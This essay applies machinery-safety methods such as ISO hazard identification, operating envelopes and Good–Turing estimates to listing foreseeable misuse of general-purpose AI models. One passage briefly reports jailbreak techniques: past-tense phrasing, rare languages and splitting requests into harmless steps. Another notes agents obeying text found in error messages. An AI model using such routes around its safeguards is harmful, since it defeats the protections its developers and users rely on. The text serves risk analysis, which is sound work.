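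The European Parliament was slower and had time to react to ChatGPT. In June 2023 it voted to make developers of "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models, identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. This duty applied whatever the model was used for. Under the compromise of December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model had to provide documentation, but only those whose models posed systemic risk had to assess risks.

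### Usage policies and restricted access

Developers can also try to restore limits themselves, most easily through a usage policy that lists forbidden uses in the terms of service. But forbidding a predictable use only turns it into foreseeable misuse, as with the saw maker whose manual allows "boards only".

Machine designers distinguish between informing the operator of a limit and enforcing it. A crane may have a plate that states the heaviest permitted load, and it may also have a device that stops the hoist when the load is too heavy. ISO calls the second a limiting device because it prevents the machine from exceeding a designed limit. A usage policy works like the plate. It warns honest users and gives the developer grounds for closing an account, but the model can still do everything the policy prohibits.

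Article 25 also gives providers a reason to write broad exclusions. Suppose a company rules out all high-risk uses of its general chatbot, and a college uses it to mark entrance exams anyway. The college becomes the provider of a high-risk system and loses its claim to the chatbot company's help. It then has to assess a product it didn't build, with less information than it would otherwise have.

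Restricted access does more, because it changes who can use the model. A developer might limit a model that is good at finding software flaws to security companies whose identity it has checked. The developer can then make reasonable assumptions about its users' skills and motives. ISO's draft lists restricted user access as one of the use limits, and machine makers similarly sell some equipment only to trained professionals.

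A developer that restricts who can use a model can still assume little about what those users will do with it. Staff at a security company may use the same model to draft contracts or discuss a medical complaint, and somebody may steal or resell an account. The restriction also works only if the developer keeps the weights private, and it offers very little protection for a chatbot that anyone can sign up for.

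### A declared operating envelope

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes borrowing a method from self-driving cars. Their makers define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which the car is designed to work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow, so a safety claim has to state the conditions it covers.

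Khlaaf, a safety engineer then at the security company Trail of Bits, argues that general-purpose models lack a defined operating envelope and have too many applications for their risks to be evaluated. Aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf sees no reason for AI assessors to start with every conceivable task.

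The proposed envelope has five categories:

- the application, with seventeen fields such as health, law and education
- the people involved, from end users to those whose data trained the model
- the "vector", meaning the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics such as age, disability and language
- assets that need protecting, such as data and money

Assessors have to go through every category, including those that don't look risky. A model that companies will use in several fields needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same fault can have different causes and consequences in each. The category for people is unusually detailed, with nine roles for a human who supervises an AI system, including one called "warm body". Khlaaf warns that a vaguely defined human role hides risks.

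Setting limits of use would work well for the homework tutor. Its maker could declare that pupils aged 11 to 16 will use it for mathematics, in English, through a text window, and that a teacher will read any conversation the software flags. An assessor could then ask two questions that would not come up in a test of the model alone: what happens to a pupil who reads English poorly, and how the teacher should handle forty flagged conversations in one afternoon.

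The developer of the underlying model would have much more to do. Khlaaf's seventeen fields and eight main groups of people already make 136 combinations, before counting the other three categories. The developer could assess the most common or most dangerous uses and declare the rest outside the envelope. Unless it also blocked those other uses, the declaration would only state a limit, like the plate on a crane. It would still be more informative than a usage policy, since an integrator could see which uses the developer had examined.

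A model is also harder to keep within its limits of use than a car is. A car can often detect from its maps and sensors that it is leaving the motorway or that snow has started to fall. An AI tutor has only the pupil's words to go on, so it may not be able to tell whether a question about how quickly a poison spreads through the blood is an exercise on exponential functions.

### Is safety a property of the model?

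If limits depend so heavily on context, assessing a model on its own may be pointless. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningful only after specifying where and how people will use the system. Machine designers set limits first for the same reason.

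Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model that writes the email. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They make the same point about students who cheat on homework, since the model isn't told whether a question is an assignment.

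*Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that calling a model safe means nothing without a stated use and a standard to meet, and that a developer that releases a model without them has released an unsafe model. Engineers, for example, can rate a metal rod for a certain load in a certain temperature range and test whether it fails. As one commenter objected, a rod in a car is just as strong whether or not a standard for it exists, but without one the buyer has no good reason to rely on the rod.

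In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and that a blanket rule either way doesn't help. Another reason to look at the model is that some harms need no integrator. A fraudster can use the developer's own chatbot, or download published weights and run them at home. In both cases, no company other than the developer supplies a context or sets limits.

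Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the developer still can't tell the fraudster from an advertiser, and for a single email they are right. But one of their own examples shows that missing context doesn't always rule out a limit on the model. A model can't know whether the person in a nude picture has consented to it, yet they think it worthwhile for a developer to refuse all such pictures, because this hinders honest users much less than refusing all emails would. The decision therefore depends on how much legitimate use a blanket limit would prevent, which is nearly all of it for email and very little for instructions to build a nerve agent.

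They also exempt sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. EU law has gone further since 2 December 2026, banning the use of AI to generate such material or to generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These limits apply whatever purpose a provider has declared.

The essay's argument is weaker for models that act than for models that write. The essay dates from March 2024, when people mostly used models to produce text and attackers had to carry out the rest of an attack themselves. An agent that can scan a company's network, break in and cover its tracks performs most of the harmful steps. Developers can test for that ability before they know who the users will be. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend such testing as an early warning of what attackers will be able to do.

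### Where the robot comparison fails

The division of work used for robot arms is a sensible starting point for models. The developer should assess its model's abilities and how people use it directly, and the integrator should set the limits for its own product. But the arrangement for robots depends on several conditions that don't hold for models.

A robot arm can't do useful work, such as welding, until someone integrates it into a larger system. A general-purpose model with a chat window can be used immediately, without a specific application, so it is both a component and a finished product. Machinery law has no category for a product that is both. A developer that treats its model only as a component will leave out the people who use it directly when setting the limits of use.

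Robot arms and models also differ in the figures that makers can give integrators. An arm's reach and speed are upper bounds, so a fence built for them will hold whatever program the arm runs. Tests of a model mostly establish lower bounds on its abilities. A model that writes working malicious software in a test has that ability, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, additional tools or further training.

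Testers can sometimes support a broader claim. One comment on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* credits the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4, with showing that the model was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that wasn't already dangerous. That claim is closer to a robot arm's rating. But it depended on GPT-4 being too weak to cause certain kinds of trouble, so it is little evidence about more capable models.

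The boundary between integrator and user is also less clear for general-purpose AI models, because anyone who types into a chatbot can give it a new task in one sentence. In a robot cell, the integrator decides what the arm will do, and an operator who presses "start" doesn't change that. The maker of the homework tutor may have set careful limits, but every pupil can try to use the tutor for something else.

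Finally, a developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace the model without the integrator changing anything in its product. The new version may answer differently or have abilities that the old one lacked. A robot maker can update software too, but the update doesn't change the length of the robot's arm. When the model changes, the integrator's limits for the tutor may go out of date, and the integrator will find out only if the developer tells it or it repeats its own tests.

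## How machine designers list misuse

After setting a machine's limits, the designer works through everything people will do with it and asks how each activity could hurt someone. Designers find most of the specific misuses during this step, called hazard identification. ISO/TR 14121-2, a guide to risk assessment methods, calls it the most important step.

### Tasks, machine states and behaviour

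The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 lists three things for designers to examine, starting with what people do. It requires them to consider at least fifteen tasks: setting, testing, programming, changing tools, starting, feeding, removing the product, stopping, emergency stopping, clearing a jam, restarting after an unplanned stop, fault-finding, cleaning, preventive maintenance and repair. Only a few of these are ordinary production, and many of the others put people's hands where they would never go while the machine is cutting. Designers must also look for hazards that aren't tied to any task, such as lightning or a burst hydraulic hose.

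The second is the state of the machine, which either works as intended or malfunctions. ISO gives eight reasons for malfunctions. With a bench saw, the cause might be a board with an unexpected knot, a worn part, a power cut or a damaged floor. The newer reasons include a cybersecurity breach and "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence. The state matters because people act differently around a machine that has stopped working. A joiner who would never reach towards a spinning blade may well reach towards a stalled one, which can start again when the jam clears.

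The third is how people behave. ISO gives seven examples:

- losing control of the machine, mostly a problem with hand-held and mobile ones
- reflexes when something goes wrong, such as grabbing a board that has started to slip
- lack of concentration, stress or carelessness
- taking the "path of least resistance" to get a task done
- pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances
- the behaviour of particular groups, such as children or people with disabilities
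- accidental actions by untrained people that put a safety function out of action

Designers can look for the causes of some of this behaviour. In a report on ergonomics, ISO traces lapses of attention to discomfort, which can come from awkward postures, repetitive movements or a poor view of the work. If a saw table is so low that a tall joiner has to stoop all afternoon, the designer can predict roughly when the joiner's attention will lapse.

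### Hazard tables and two directions of search

The designer also needs to know what kinds of harm to look for. The draft's Annex B lists ten groups of hazards in a table: mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation, materials and substances, ergonomics, the surrounding environment, and combinations of these. One column gives origins, such as "moving elements", and another gives consequences, such as "crushing". Entries in the same row don't necessarily correspond, so the designer picks words from each column and joins them into a description, such as crushing due to moving elements.

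Other tables list tasks by phase of the machine's life and hazardous events by origin. Under "control system", for example, ISO lists unexpected start-up and failure to stop moving parts. An event can have several causes, which may have causes of their own.

ISO tells designers to record every hazard, even one that a measure against another hazard already deals with. For example, a guard that keeps fingers away from a saw blade also catches splinters. If the maker later replaces the guard with a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near, nothing will catch the splinters, and the maker may overlook this unless the hazard is on record.

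ISO describes two ways a team can search for what could go wrong. A top-down search starts from a checklist of harms and works back to what could cause each one. For "severed finger", the team asks how it could happen during every task and with every part of the saw. The checklist may be incomplete, though, and an inexperienced team won't necessarily notice. A bottom-up search starts from the hazards and considers everything that could go wrong with each one, whether a part fails or a person makes a mistake. This can be more thorough, but it can also take so long that no company would pay for it.

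ISO also provides a form that works with either direction. The team first chooses which parts of the machine and which phases of its life to examine. It then lists the tasks and, for each task in each danger zone, records the hazard, who is exposed, what they are doing and how that could lead to harm. Entries should be specific, such as "the press may come down on someone's fingers while they adjust the workpiece" rather than just "crushing".

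The team should include someone who has operated or maintained such machines, someone who knows their accident history and someone who understands human factors. Operators are especially useful for finding misuse because, as ISO points out, the easiest way to do a task can differ from the way in the manual. A designer who has only read the manual is unlikely to guess the difference.

### A bench saw in 105 pairs

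ISO doesn't tell designers to combine the task list with the behaviour list, but combining them is a simple way to avoid skipping anything on either. Fifteen tasks and seven kinds of behaviour make 105 pairs. A basic bench saw needs no programming, which removes seven of them, and many of the rest lead nowhere or repeat each other. These five lead somewhere:

| Task | Behaviour | What the person does | Hazardous event |
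|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing a jam | Pressure to keep the machine running | Flicks out a wedged offcut with a finger while the blade is turning | Contact with the blade |
| Changing the blade | Lack of concentration | Forgets to unplug the saw and leans on the start button while loosening the nut | Unexpected start-up |
| Testing | Path of least resistance | Leaves the guard off between trial cuts to save refitting it each time | Contact with the blade |
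| Feeding | Reflex | Lunges across the blade to catch a long board that is tipping off the table | Contact with the blade |
| Cleaning | Accidental action by an untrained person | Takes off the riving knife to reach the sawdust and doesn't put it back | Ejection of the board at a later cut |

The riving knife is a steel plate behind the blade that stops the cut from closing and pinching the blade. Without the knife, kickback is more likely.

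Three of these rows match advice from a safety regulator. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Circular saw benches* tells workshops to replace guards before making trial cuts, to support large pieces with extension tables and roller stands, and to fit a riving knife to every circular saw. Regulators seldom give such advice unless some workshops have not been taking these precautions.

The last row is the easiest to miss. An apprentice who cleans a stopped, unplugged saw is in little danger, so a team that looked only at cleaning could miss the hazard. The injury happens later, during feeding, and the person hurt may not know that the riving knife is missing. The team has to ask what can happen during each task and what condition the task leaves the machine in.

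The machine can be operating normally or malfunctioning for one of eight reasons, so the 105 pairs become 945 combinations. In practice, a team would add a malfunction only where it changes what people do, as a power cut might during a blade change.

Even a long grid leaves out any misuse that isn't part of a listed task. For example, standing on the saw table to reach a shelf isn't setting, feeding or cleaning, so no pair in the grid covers it. ISO presents the fifteen tasks as a minimum, and a good team would add others, but the team can't work out from the grid which ones to add.

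ISO uses a different approach in a worked example about a spindle moulder, a woodworking machine that shapes the edges of boards with a cutter on a vertical shaft. The example lists six foreseeable misuses:

- working other materials, such as stone, metal or wood with nails in it
- working pieces of an unsuitable shape, such as round ones
- cutting tenons, the tongues that fit into the slots of a joint
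- using the wrong cutting tools
- fitting spare parts that the maker didn't specify
- letting untrained people operate the machine

Nearly all of these reverse something in the description of intended use. The machine is meant for experienced operators working with wood, so the misuses include using it on metal and letting a beginner operate it. This method finds misuses that the grid could easily miss, but it also misses some. Earlier in the same example, ISO lists common causes of accidents on these machines, including working without a guard, with the wrong guard, or without guides and jigs, and none of these is among the six misuses.

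In this example, specialists wrote a list of misuses that left out behaviour they had just described as a common cause of accidents. It is only an illustration, and the finished design does have guards, so the designer did not ignore the cutter. A team that uses one method would benefit from checking its list against one made with another method, and against the accident records.

### What machine-specific standards record

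Few makers of ordinary machines have to list hazards from scratch, because a type C standard usually covers the common ones. A recent example is ISO's *Mobile road construction machinery* (February 2026) for road-milling machines, which strip old asphalt with a rotating toothed drum. The standard covers the machines' significant hazards, except lightning and vibration, in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and refers readers to an annex for the misuse.

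The annex lists significant hazards, meaning those that need specific action, so readers have to infer from the requirements which misuses the committee had in mind. For example, workers replacing worn teeth have to turn the drum to reach the next row, and it would be quick to open the rear guard and let the engine turn it. ISO requires that with this guard open, the drum can turn only by hand or in a maintenance mode. In that mode, the drum's edge may move no faster than 0.25 metres per second, a worker has to keep hold of the control, and the drum must stop after a quarter of a turn or four seconds.

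Other requirements suggest other misuses. The driver can raise powered side guards to pass an obstacle and might then leave them up, so the guards must return to their normal position when the driver lets go of the controls, unless the drum has stopped. The machine can also jump backwards when the driver lowers the turning drum onto the road. ISO offers several remedies, such as lowering the drum more slowly or restricting reverse travel while the drum is turning, and requires a keep-clear sign at the rear.

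Writing misuse down as requirements makes compliance easy to check. An inspector can measure a quarter turn without agreeing with the maker about how careless road workers are. But this leaves out the reason for the rule. If a maker invents a drum with teeth that workers can replace from outside, the maker can't tell from the standard which behaviour the quarter turn was meant to control, and has to guess whether the new design deals with it.

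Misuse can also get little attention in these documents. The final draft of ISO's *Mobile road construction machinery* (2025), which sets out the common requirements for the whole series, referred readers to an annex for foreseeable misuse, but that annex contained an example of a noise declaration. For bench saws, ISO (2024) lists the significant hazards in an annex and adds that foreseeable misuse "has been considered too". The draft of the next edition treats misuse and intended use equally in its scope, which now covers hazards "under conditions of misuse which are reasonably foreseeable".

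Under the 2025 draft of ISO 12100, a maker who uses a type C standard must still check that it fits the machine and covers all its significant hazards. For the hazards it covers, the maker can apply the listed measures without estimating each risk again, because ISO assumes that a team of experts has already done so. Any other hazard needs a full assessment. For example, a company that adds a motorised feed to a bench saw would have to check whether the standard covers the new ways a hand could get trapped.

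### Drivers and surgeons

Driver assistance systems are harder to analyse with a task list, because the driver's task is the same from one minute to the next and the misuse often lies in what the driver believes. The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, including those from foreseeable misuse. It offers a method based on guide words, short prompts that analysts apply to each step of an activity. Chemical engineers have long used prompts such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to ask what could go wrong with the flow in a pipe.

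The prompts for drivers follow the stages in which a person recognises a situation, judges what to do and acts. Suppose a car can steer itself and hold its speed on a motorway, but needs the driver to keep watching the road. In recognising the situation, the driver might mistake the warning chime for a phone. In judging what to do, she might understand the warning but decide, after fifty kilometres without incident, that the car can manage. In acting, she might press the wrong button when she means to switch the system off, or deliberately hang a weight on the steering wheel so that the car registers a hand. The analysts then place each misuse in a traffic situation, such as roadworks in the rain, and work out what the car would do.

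The stages help designers choose a remedy as well as find misuses. A more distinctive chime would help a driver who mistook it for a phone, but not one who recognised it and decided to ignore it. The seven behaviours in the ISO 12100 draft don't separate the stages. For example, "lack of concentration" could mean that someone didn't notice a warning or that they missed a button.

Medical devices can also be misused by experts who have good reasons for doing so. According to *ISO 14971 Fundamentals* (Agarwal, 2023), the risk management standard for medical devices requires manufacturers to document foreseeable misuse, which it defines in almost the same words as ISO 12100. Many manufacturers rely on a separate usability standard to do this, which covers correct use and mistakes such as misreading a dial. The usability standard can help identify deliberate departures from the intended use,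 but it gives no guidance on assessing or reducing the resulting risks.

Agarwal gives the example of surgical mesh. The US Food and Drug Administration warned that surgeons were increasingly using mesh in breast surgery, although it had not cleared or approved any mesh for that purpose. The agency doesn't regulate the practice of medicine, so surgeons may use their professional judgement, but under the standard this is misuse. A search for slips and lapses would probably miss it, because a surgeon can use the mesh this way without making a handling error. The manufacturer would do better to ask what else a skilled person might find the product useful for. Agarwal notes that behaviour which is readily predictable in one market may not be in another, so the answer may vary by country.

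### How complete the list can be

ISO describes its hazard tables as "not exhaustive". In its guidance on methods, it does not expect different teams estimating the risks of similar situations to agree in every detail. It recommends that another competent person review the assessment. Even so, the designers of an ordinary bench saw have fairly good reasons to think their list of hazards is nearly complete.

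A saw can injure people in a limited number of ways. Its energy comes from one motor, and most of the serious injuries involve the blade, the board or the electricity supply. Noise and dust do slower damage, but every saw produces them and makers can measure both. People have been feeding boards into saws and replacing blunt blades for generations, so a new saw design adds few new tasks. If one company's team forgets something, the committee that wrote the type C standard may have included it.

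The list of misuses is probably much less complete than the list of hazards, but for a saw this often doesn't matter. Three of the five misuses in the table end in contact with the blade, and so do many that nobody has thought of. A guard over the blade can protect a hand that comes near it because of a reflex, a dare or a dropped pencil, even if the designer thought only of the reflex.

This protection fails when the misuse is removing the guard. If the operator leaves it off between trial cuts, it can't protect him from any other mistake he makes near the blade, including those the designer never listed. The apprentice who doesn't refit the riving knife leaves the next person to use the saw with the same problem. A team with time to examine only some of the 105 pairs should therefore start with the tasks that give people a reason to take a safeguard off.

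## Listing misuse when the uses are open-ended

The designer of a bench saw can find misuse by pairing each of fifteen tasks with each of seven kinds of behaviour, which gives 105 pairs. The developer of a general-purpose model could try the same with fifteen broad tasks, such as summarising, translating, drafting letters and writing code. The resulting list looks complete because almost anything people do with a chatbot fits under one of these tasks.

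Most of these pairs are too vague to describe a hazard, though. A saw's designer can work out from the task alone where the operator's hands are, but "summarising" combined with "lack of concentration" covers both a student who skims the summary of a novel and a nurse who doesn't notice that a summary has left out a patient's allergy. To separate these cases, the developer has to record who is summarising what and for whom, and then the list has no natural end.

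The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than a hundred experts helped to prepare, likewise finds that general-purpose AI has so many uses that it is very hard to design tests that anticipate every failure. Developers and regulators also struggle to monitor what a model is already used for, so listing existing uses doesn't solve the problem.

A guard over a saw blade protects against many misuses that the manufacturer didn't list. Misuse of a general-purpose AI model can cause harm in many different places, such as a hospital ward or a bank account, so no single safeguard can do the same.

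### Abilities that appear after release

Unlike a saw, a model can gain abilities after its release, even without any change to its weights. This can happen when an integrator connects it to a payment system or a user discovers a prompt that gets better answers. The developer may also let the model use more computing power on each answer, which Bengio and colleagues say has led to particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. Each change adds uses that were not possible when the developer made the list.

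Hazards can also appear when an integrator changes something that seems unrelated to safety. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. A company that made its homework tutor friendlier would probably see no reason to repeat its search for hazards, and the usual tests might not reveal the new errors.

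### Attackers and other programs

A tired joiner will misuse a machine in a particular way just as often whether or not its designer thought of that misuse. But people who want to use an AI model to cause harm try one request after another until they find something the developer overlooked, and then they tell each other. A misuse can therefore become more common because it was missing from the developer's list.

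Researchers have bypassed a model's training to refuse harmful requests just by putting the requests in the past tense, according to Bengio and colleagues. Others have done so by writing in a language that was rare in the training data, or by splitting a request into harmless-looking steps. A developer who lists "asks for help with a break-in" as a misuse could therefore still miss a user who asks how burglars used to break into houses.

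Sometimes the user is another program, such as a shopping agent. ISO's seven kinds of behaviour include reflexes, stress and carelessness, which don't apply to a program. But an agent can fail in other ways, such as repeating a failed request a thousand times or treating text in an error message as an instruction. It also won't stop when an answer looks absurd unless somebody has built in a check. The AI Act's definition of misuse covers interaction between systems, but developers have far less experience of how these programs go wrong than saw makers have of how joiners misuse saws.

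### Starting from the harm

The main alternative is to list harms and then look for the routes that lead to them, which is the top-down search that ISO describes for machines. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) recommend combining it with a search for unintended uses. They wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Their guidance lists kinds of impact for developers to consider, such as damage to a critical infrastructure sector or to democratic institutions, and provides a scale for rating their size.

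People can use a model for any number of purposes, but there may be far fewer ways to cause a severe harm, such as killing thousands of people or cutting off a city's electricity. Many different uses also have to go through the same few steps before they cause such a harm.

Suppose a developer starts with a harm, such as a gang defrauding a family of its savings. The gang has to find a victim, make contact, pose as someone the victim trusts, obtain a payment and move the money out of reach. The developer asks how its model could help with each step. The model might pick likely victims from leaked customer records, write messages that appear to come from a bank, imitate a daughter's voice or hold twenty phone conversations at once. The developer doesn't have to guess whether the gang will tell the model it is writing a novel or training bank staff, because the steps are the same either way.

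Listing harms instead of uses also makes updates easier to handle. When a developer adds speech to the model, the developer can check whether speech opens a new route to each harm on the list. Twenty severe harms would require twenty checks, whereas a list of uses would need a new entry for everything people might do with a voice.

A developer's list of harms may be nearly complete, but its list of routes to those harms is not. A gang can invent a new kind of fraud, and a model may eventually help with a step that the developer assumed only a specialist could manage. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) can make the search for routes more systematic, but they can't fill gaps in the analysts' knowledge of the model. The list of harms is short partly because the developer counts only severe ones. A list of disasters could omit the death of a man who took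 his chest pain for indigestion because a chatbot suggested it.

### Slow and diffuse harm

A search that works backwards needs an event to start from, such as a theft or an explosion, but some harms involve no such event. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken people's critical thinking. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show patterns of greater loneliness and less contact with other people. It is hard to tell whether such changes are lasting or a short period of adjustment. A single conversation with a companion app may do no harm, so a reviewer who reads it will find nothing to report.

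Machinery safety also deals with slow harm such as hearing loss, but a saw maker can measure the noise in decibels, and doctors know roughly what exposure damages hearing. AI developers have no comparable measure of how far homework help weakens a pupil's reasoning.

Harm can also build up across products. Barrett and colleagues mention that one fault in a widely used model could cause failures in several high-stakes fields at once. Each integrator might judge the fault tolerable in its own product, and only someone looking at all the products would see the total harm.

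*Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, includes a subtler example among its nine risks. Developers build certain values into a model, and if millions of people use it, the users' views may become more alike. This can happen even if none of the essays written with the model's help is objectionable. Analysts can list this harm, but they can't trace it to a request the model should have refused.

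Companies also have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A top-down search would therefore work best for severe, sudden and traceable harms, and the developer would need another way to look for the rest.

### Three lists of AI risks

A developer can draw on existing lists of harms when writing its own. Researchers and public bodies have published many, in addition to the lists in law and in companies' own safety frameworks. Three prominent ones were compiled in very different ways.

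In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues reviewed the evidence on eight risks, which they sorted into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), listed thirteen risks under the same three headings. The 2026 list is shorter because it covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, but the writers did not conclude that these risks had gone away.

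The AI Risk Repository is a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere compiled from 74 existing frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, sort its 1,725 entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines. They also record whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether it is caused on purpose, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Many entries overlap because different frameworks describe the same risk. Slattery and colleagues built the database partly because authors use the same word for different problems and also describe a single problem in different words.

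NIST's generative AI profile, published in 2024 as a supplement to its risk management framework, lists twelve risks. NIST drew on a public working group and chose risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated falsehoods. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints the profile's text.

| Subject | Bengio and colleagues (8 risks) | MIT AI Risk Initiative (24 subdomains) | NIST profile (12 risks) |
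|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Own heading | Shares a subdomain with cyberattacks | Own heading, with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Own heading | Shares a subdomain with weapons | Information security |
| False or unreliable answers | Reliability challenges | False information; lack of capability or robustness | Confabulation |
| Relying too much on AI | Risks to human autonomy | Overreliance; loss of human agency | Human-AI configuration |
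| Loss of control over AI | Own heading | AI pursuing its own goals | No heading |
| Effects on jobs | Own heading | Inequality and employment quality | No heading |
| Discrimination | Outside its scope | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance | Harmful bias and homogenisation |
| Privacy | Outside its scope | Own subdomain | Own heading |
| Environmental damage | Outside its scope | Own subdomain | Own heading |
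| Treatment of possibly sentient AI | No heading | Own subdomain | No heading |

All eight risks in the 2026 report have a counterpart among the MIT subdomains, and about six have one in the NIST profile. But the lists agree less closely than these matches suggest. One MIT subdomain, for example, covers cyberattacks, the development and use of weapons, and mass harm. A developer that marked it as complete after testing only for malicious software would have missed most of it.

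A developer that adopted a single list could also miss many risks. When the MIT researchers released the first version of the repository in 2024, the most comprehensive framework they had reviewed mentioned only 70 per cent of the risks they documented, according to FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance*.

The repository's growth offers some evidence on whether a list of harms can be complete. It began with just over 700 entries and 23 subdomains. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reported more than 1,600 entries from 65 frameworks that December, and nine further frameworks have since brought the total to 1,725. While the number of entries more than doubled, the researchers added one subdomain, for risks from interactions between AI agents. They would presumably have needed more subdomains if each new framework had contained new kinds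 of harm.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Broad categories cover almost anything, so a new kind of weapon would not require a new subdomain. The people who write frameworks also read each other's, and 74 lists that draw on the same sources can omit the same things. The one addition also matters because it concerns programs that use other programs, a kind of user that hardly existed when people wrote the earliest lists.

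### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a standard for car makers, assumes the list is incomplete. Besides providing guide words for misuse, it divides driving scenarios by whether the maker knows about them and whether they make the car behave hazardously. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a lorry in daylight | Low sun that blinds the camera |
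| Unknown | A pedestrian in a bear costume, for whom the car would stop | A lorry carrying traffic lights, which the car would take for real ones |

The maker has to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and change the car where the risk is too high. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that, for unknown hazardous scenarios, the maker has to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. Long test drives and random variations of simulated traffic can reveal unknown scenarios. The maker must also plan before release how it will monitor cars on the road, because roads and traffic rules change.

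The size of each of the four groups reflects the number of scenarios in it, not the amount of risk. Discovering a thousand rare hazardous scenarios could reduce the danger less than fixing the low-sun scenario, which happens every clear evening. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, the standard suggests sixteen methods for evaluating the remaining risk but doesn't give the number of hazardous scenarios or their frequency.

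*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes a way to decide how far the search should go. Analysts identify the scenarios within a car's operational design domain and estimate how often each occurs per hour of driving. They then choose a rate, such as once in a million hours, and find the range of conditions, such as how sharply other cars brake, that the car will encounter more extreme cases of only that often. The method counts only conditions within that range as reasonably foreseeable. ISO 12100 has no such threshold for misuse.

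A threshold like this may still be expensive to check. If most of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare scenarios, finding enough of them to be confident may cost more than any company could afford, according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). A car maker can at least sample unanticipated scenarios by driving on ordinary roads. The problem would be worse for a general-purpose model, which has no design domain to limit the scenarios.

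The standard also excludes some of the behaviour that matters most for AI. It covers foreseeable misuse by the driver, but not cybersecurity threats or "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use (ISO, 2022). ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a substitute hand that fools the check for hands on the wheel. On that reading, the standard also excludes a driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool this check, even if the analysts thought of it while searching for misuse. A developer could use the four groups for its model, but would have to add people who deliberately trick it.

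### The chance that the next case is new

Statisticians have a simple method for estimating how much a list leaves out. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. It is now known as the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ n₁/N

Here N is the number of cases collected so far, and n₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If a developer sorts 2,000 cases of misuse into types and finds 40 types with only one case each, the chance that the next case will be of a new type is about 40/2,000, or 2 per cent.

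This works because the next case to arrive is in almost the same position as a case removed at random from the 2,000. The removed case's type is missing from the other 1,999 if it was one of the 40 single cases, and the chance of picking one of those is 40 in 2,000.

The algebra gives the same result. If a type has probability p, the chance of seeing it exactly once in N independent cases is Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Summing over all types gives the expected value of n₁. Dividing by N leaves the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1), which is the expected total probability of the types missing from a sample of N − 1 cases.

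Mathematicians have also worked out how far the true share of unseen types is likely to stray from its average. For 2,000 independent cases, a bound quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a less than 1 per cent chance that the share is at least five percentage points above its average.

The method is useful for software testing because it gives a result even when the testers have found nothing dangerous. Barakat, in *Towards the absence of bugs*, quotes the computer scientist Marcel Böhme as saying that if no test has exposed an error, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next one will. An error would be a new type, so its probability is part of the total for unseen types. If none of the developer's 2,000 cases involved a weapon, for example, the chance that the next one does is at most about 2 per cent. But a service that receives a million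 such cases a day could still get 20,000 of unseen types.

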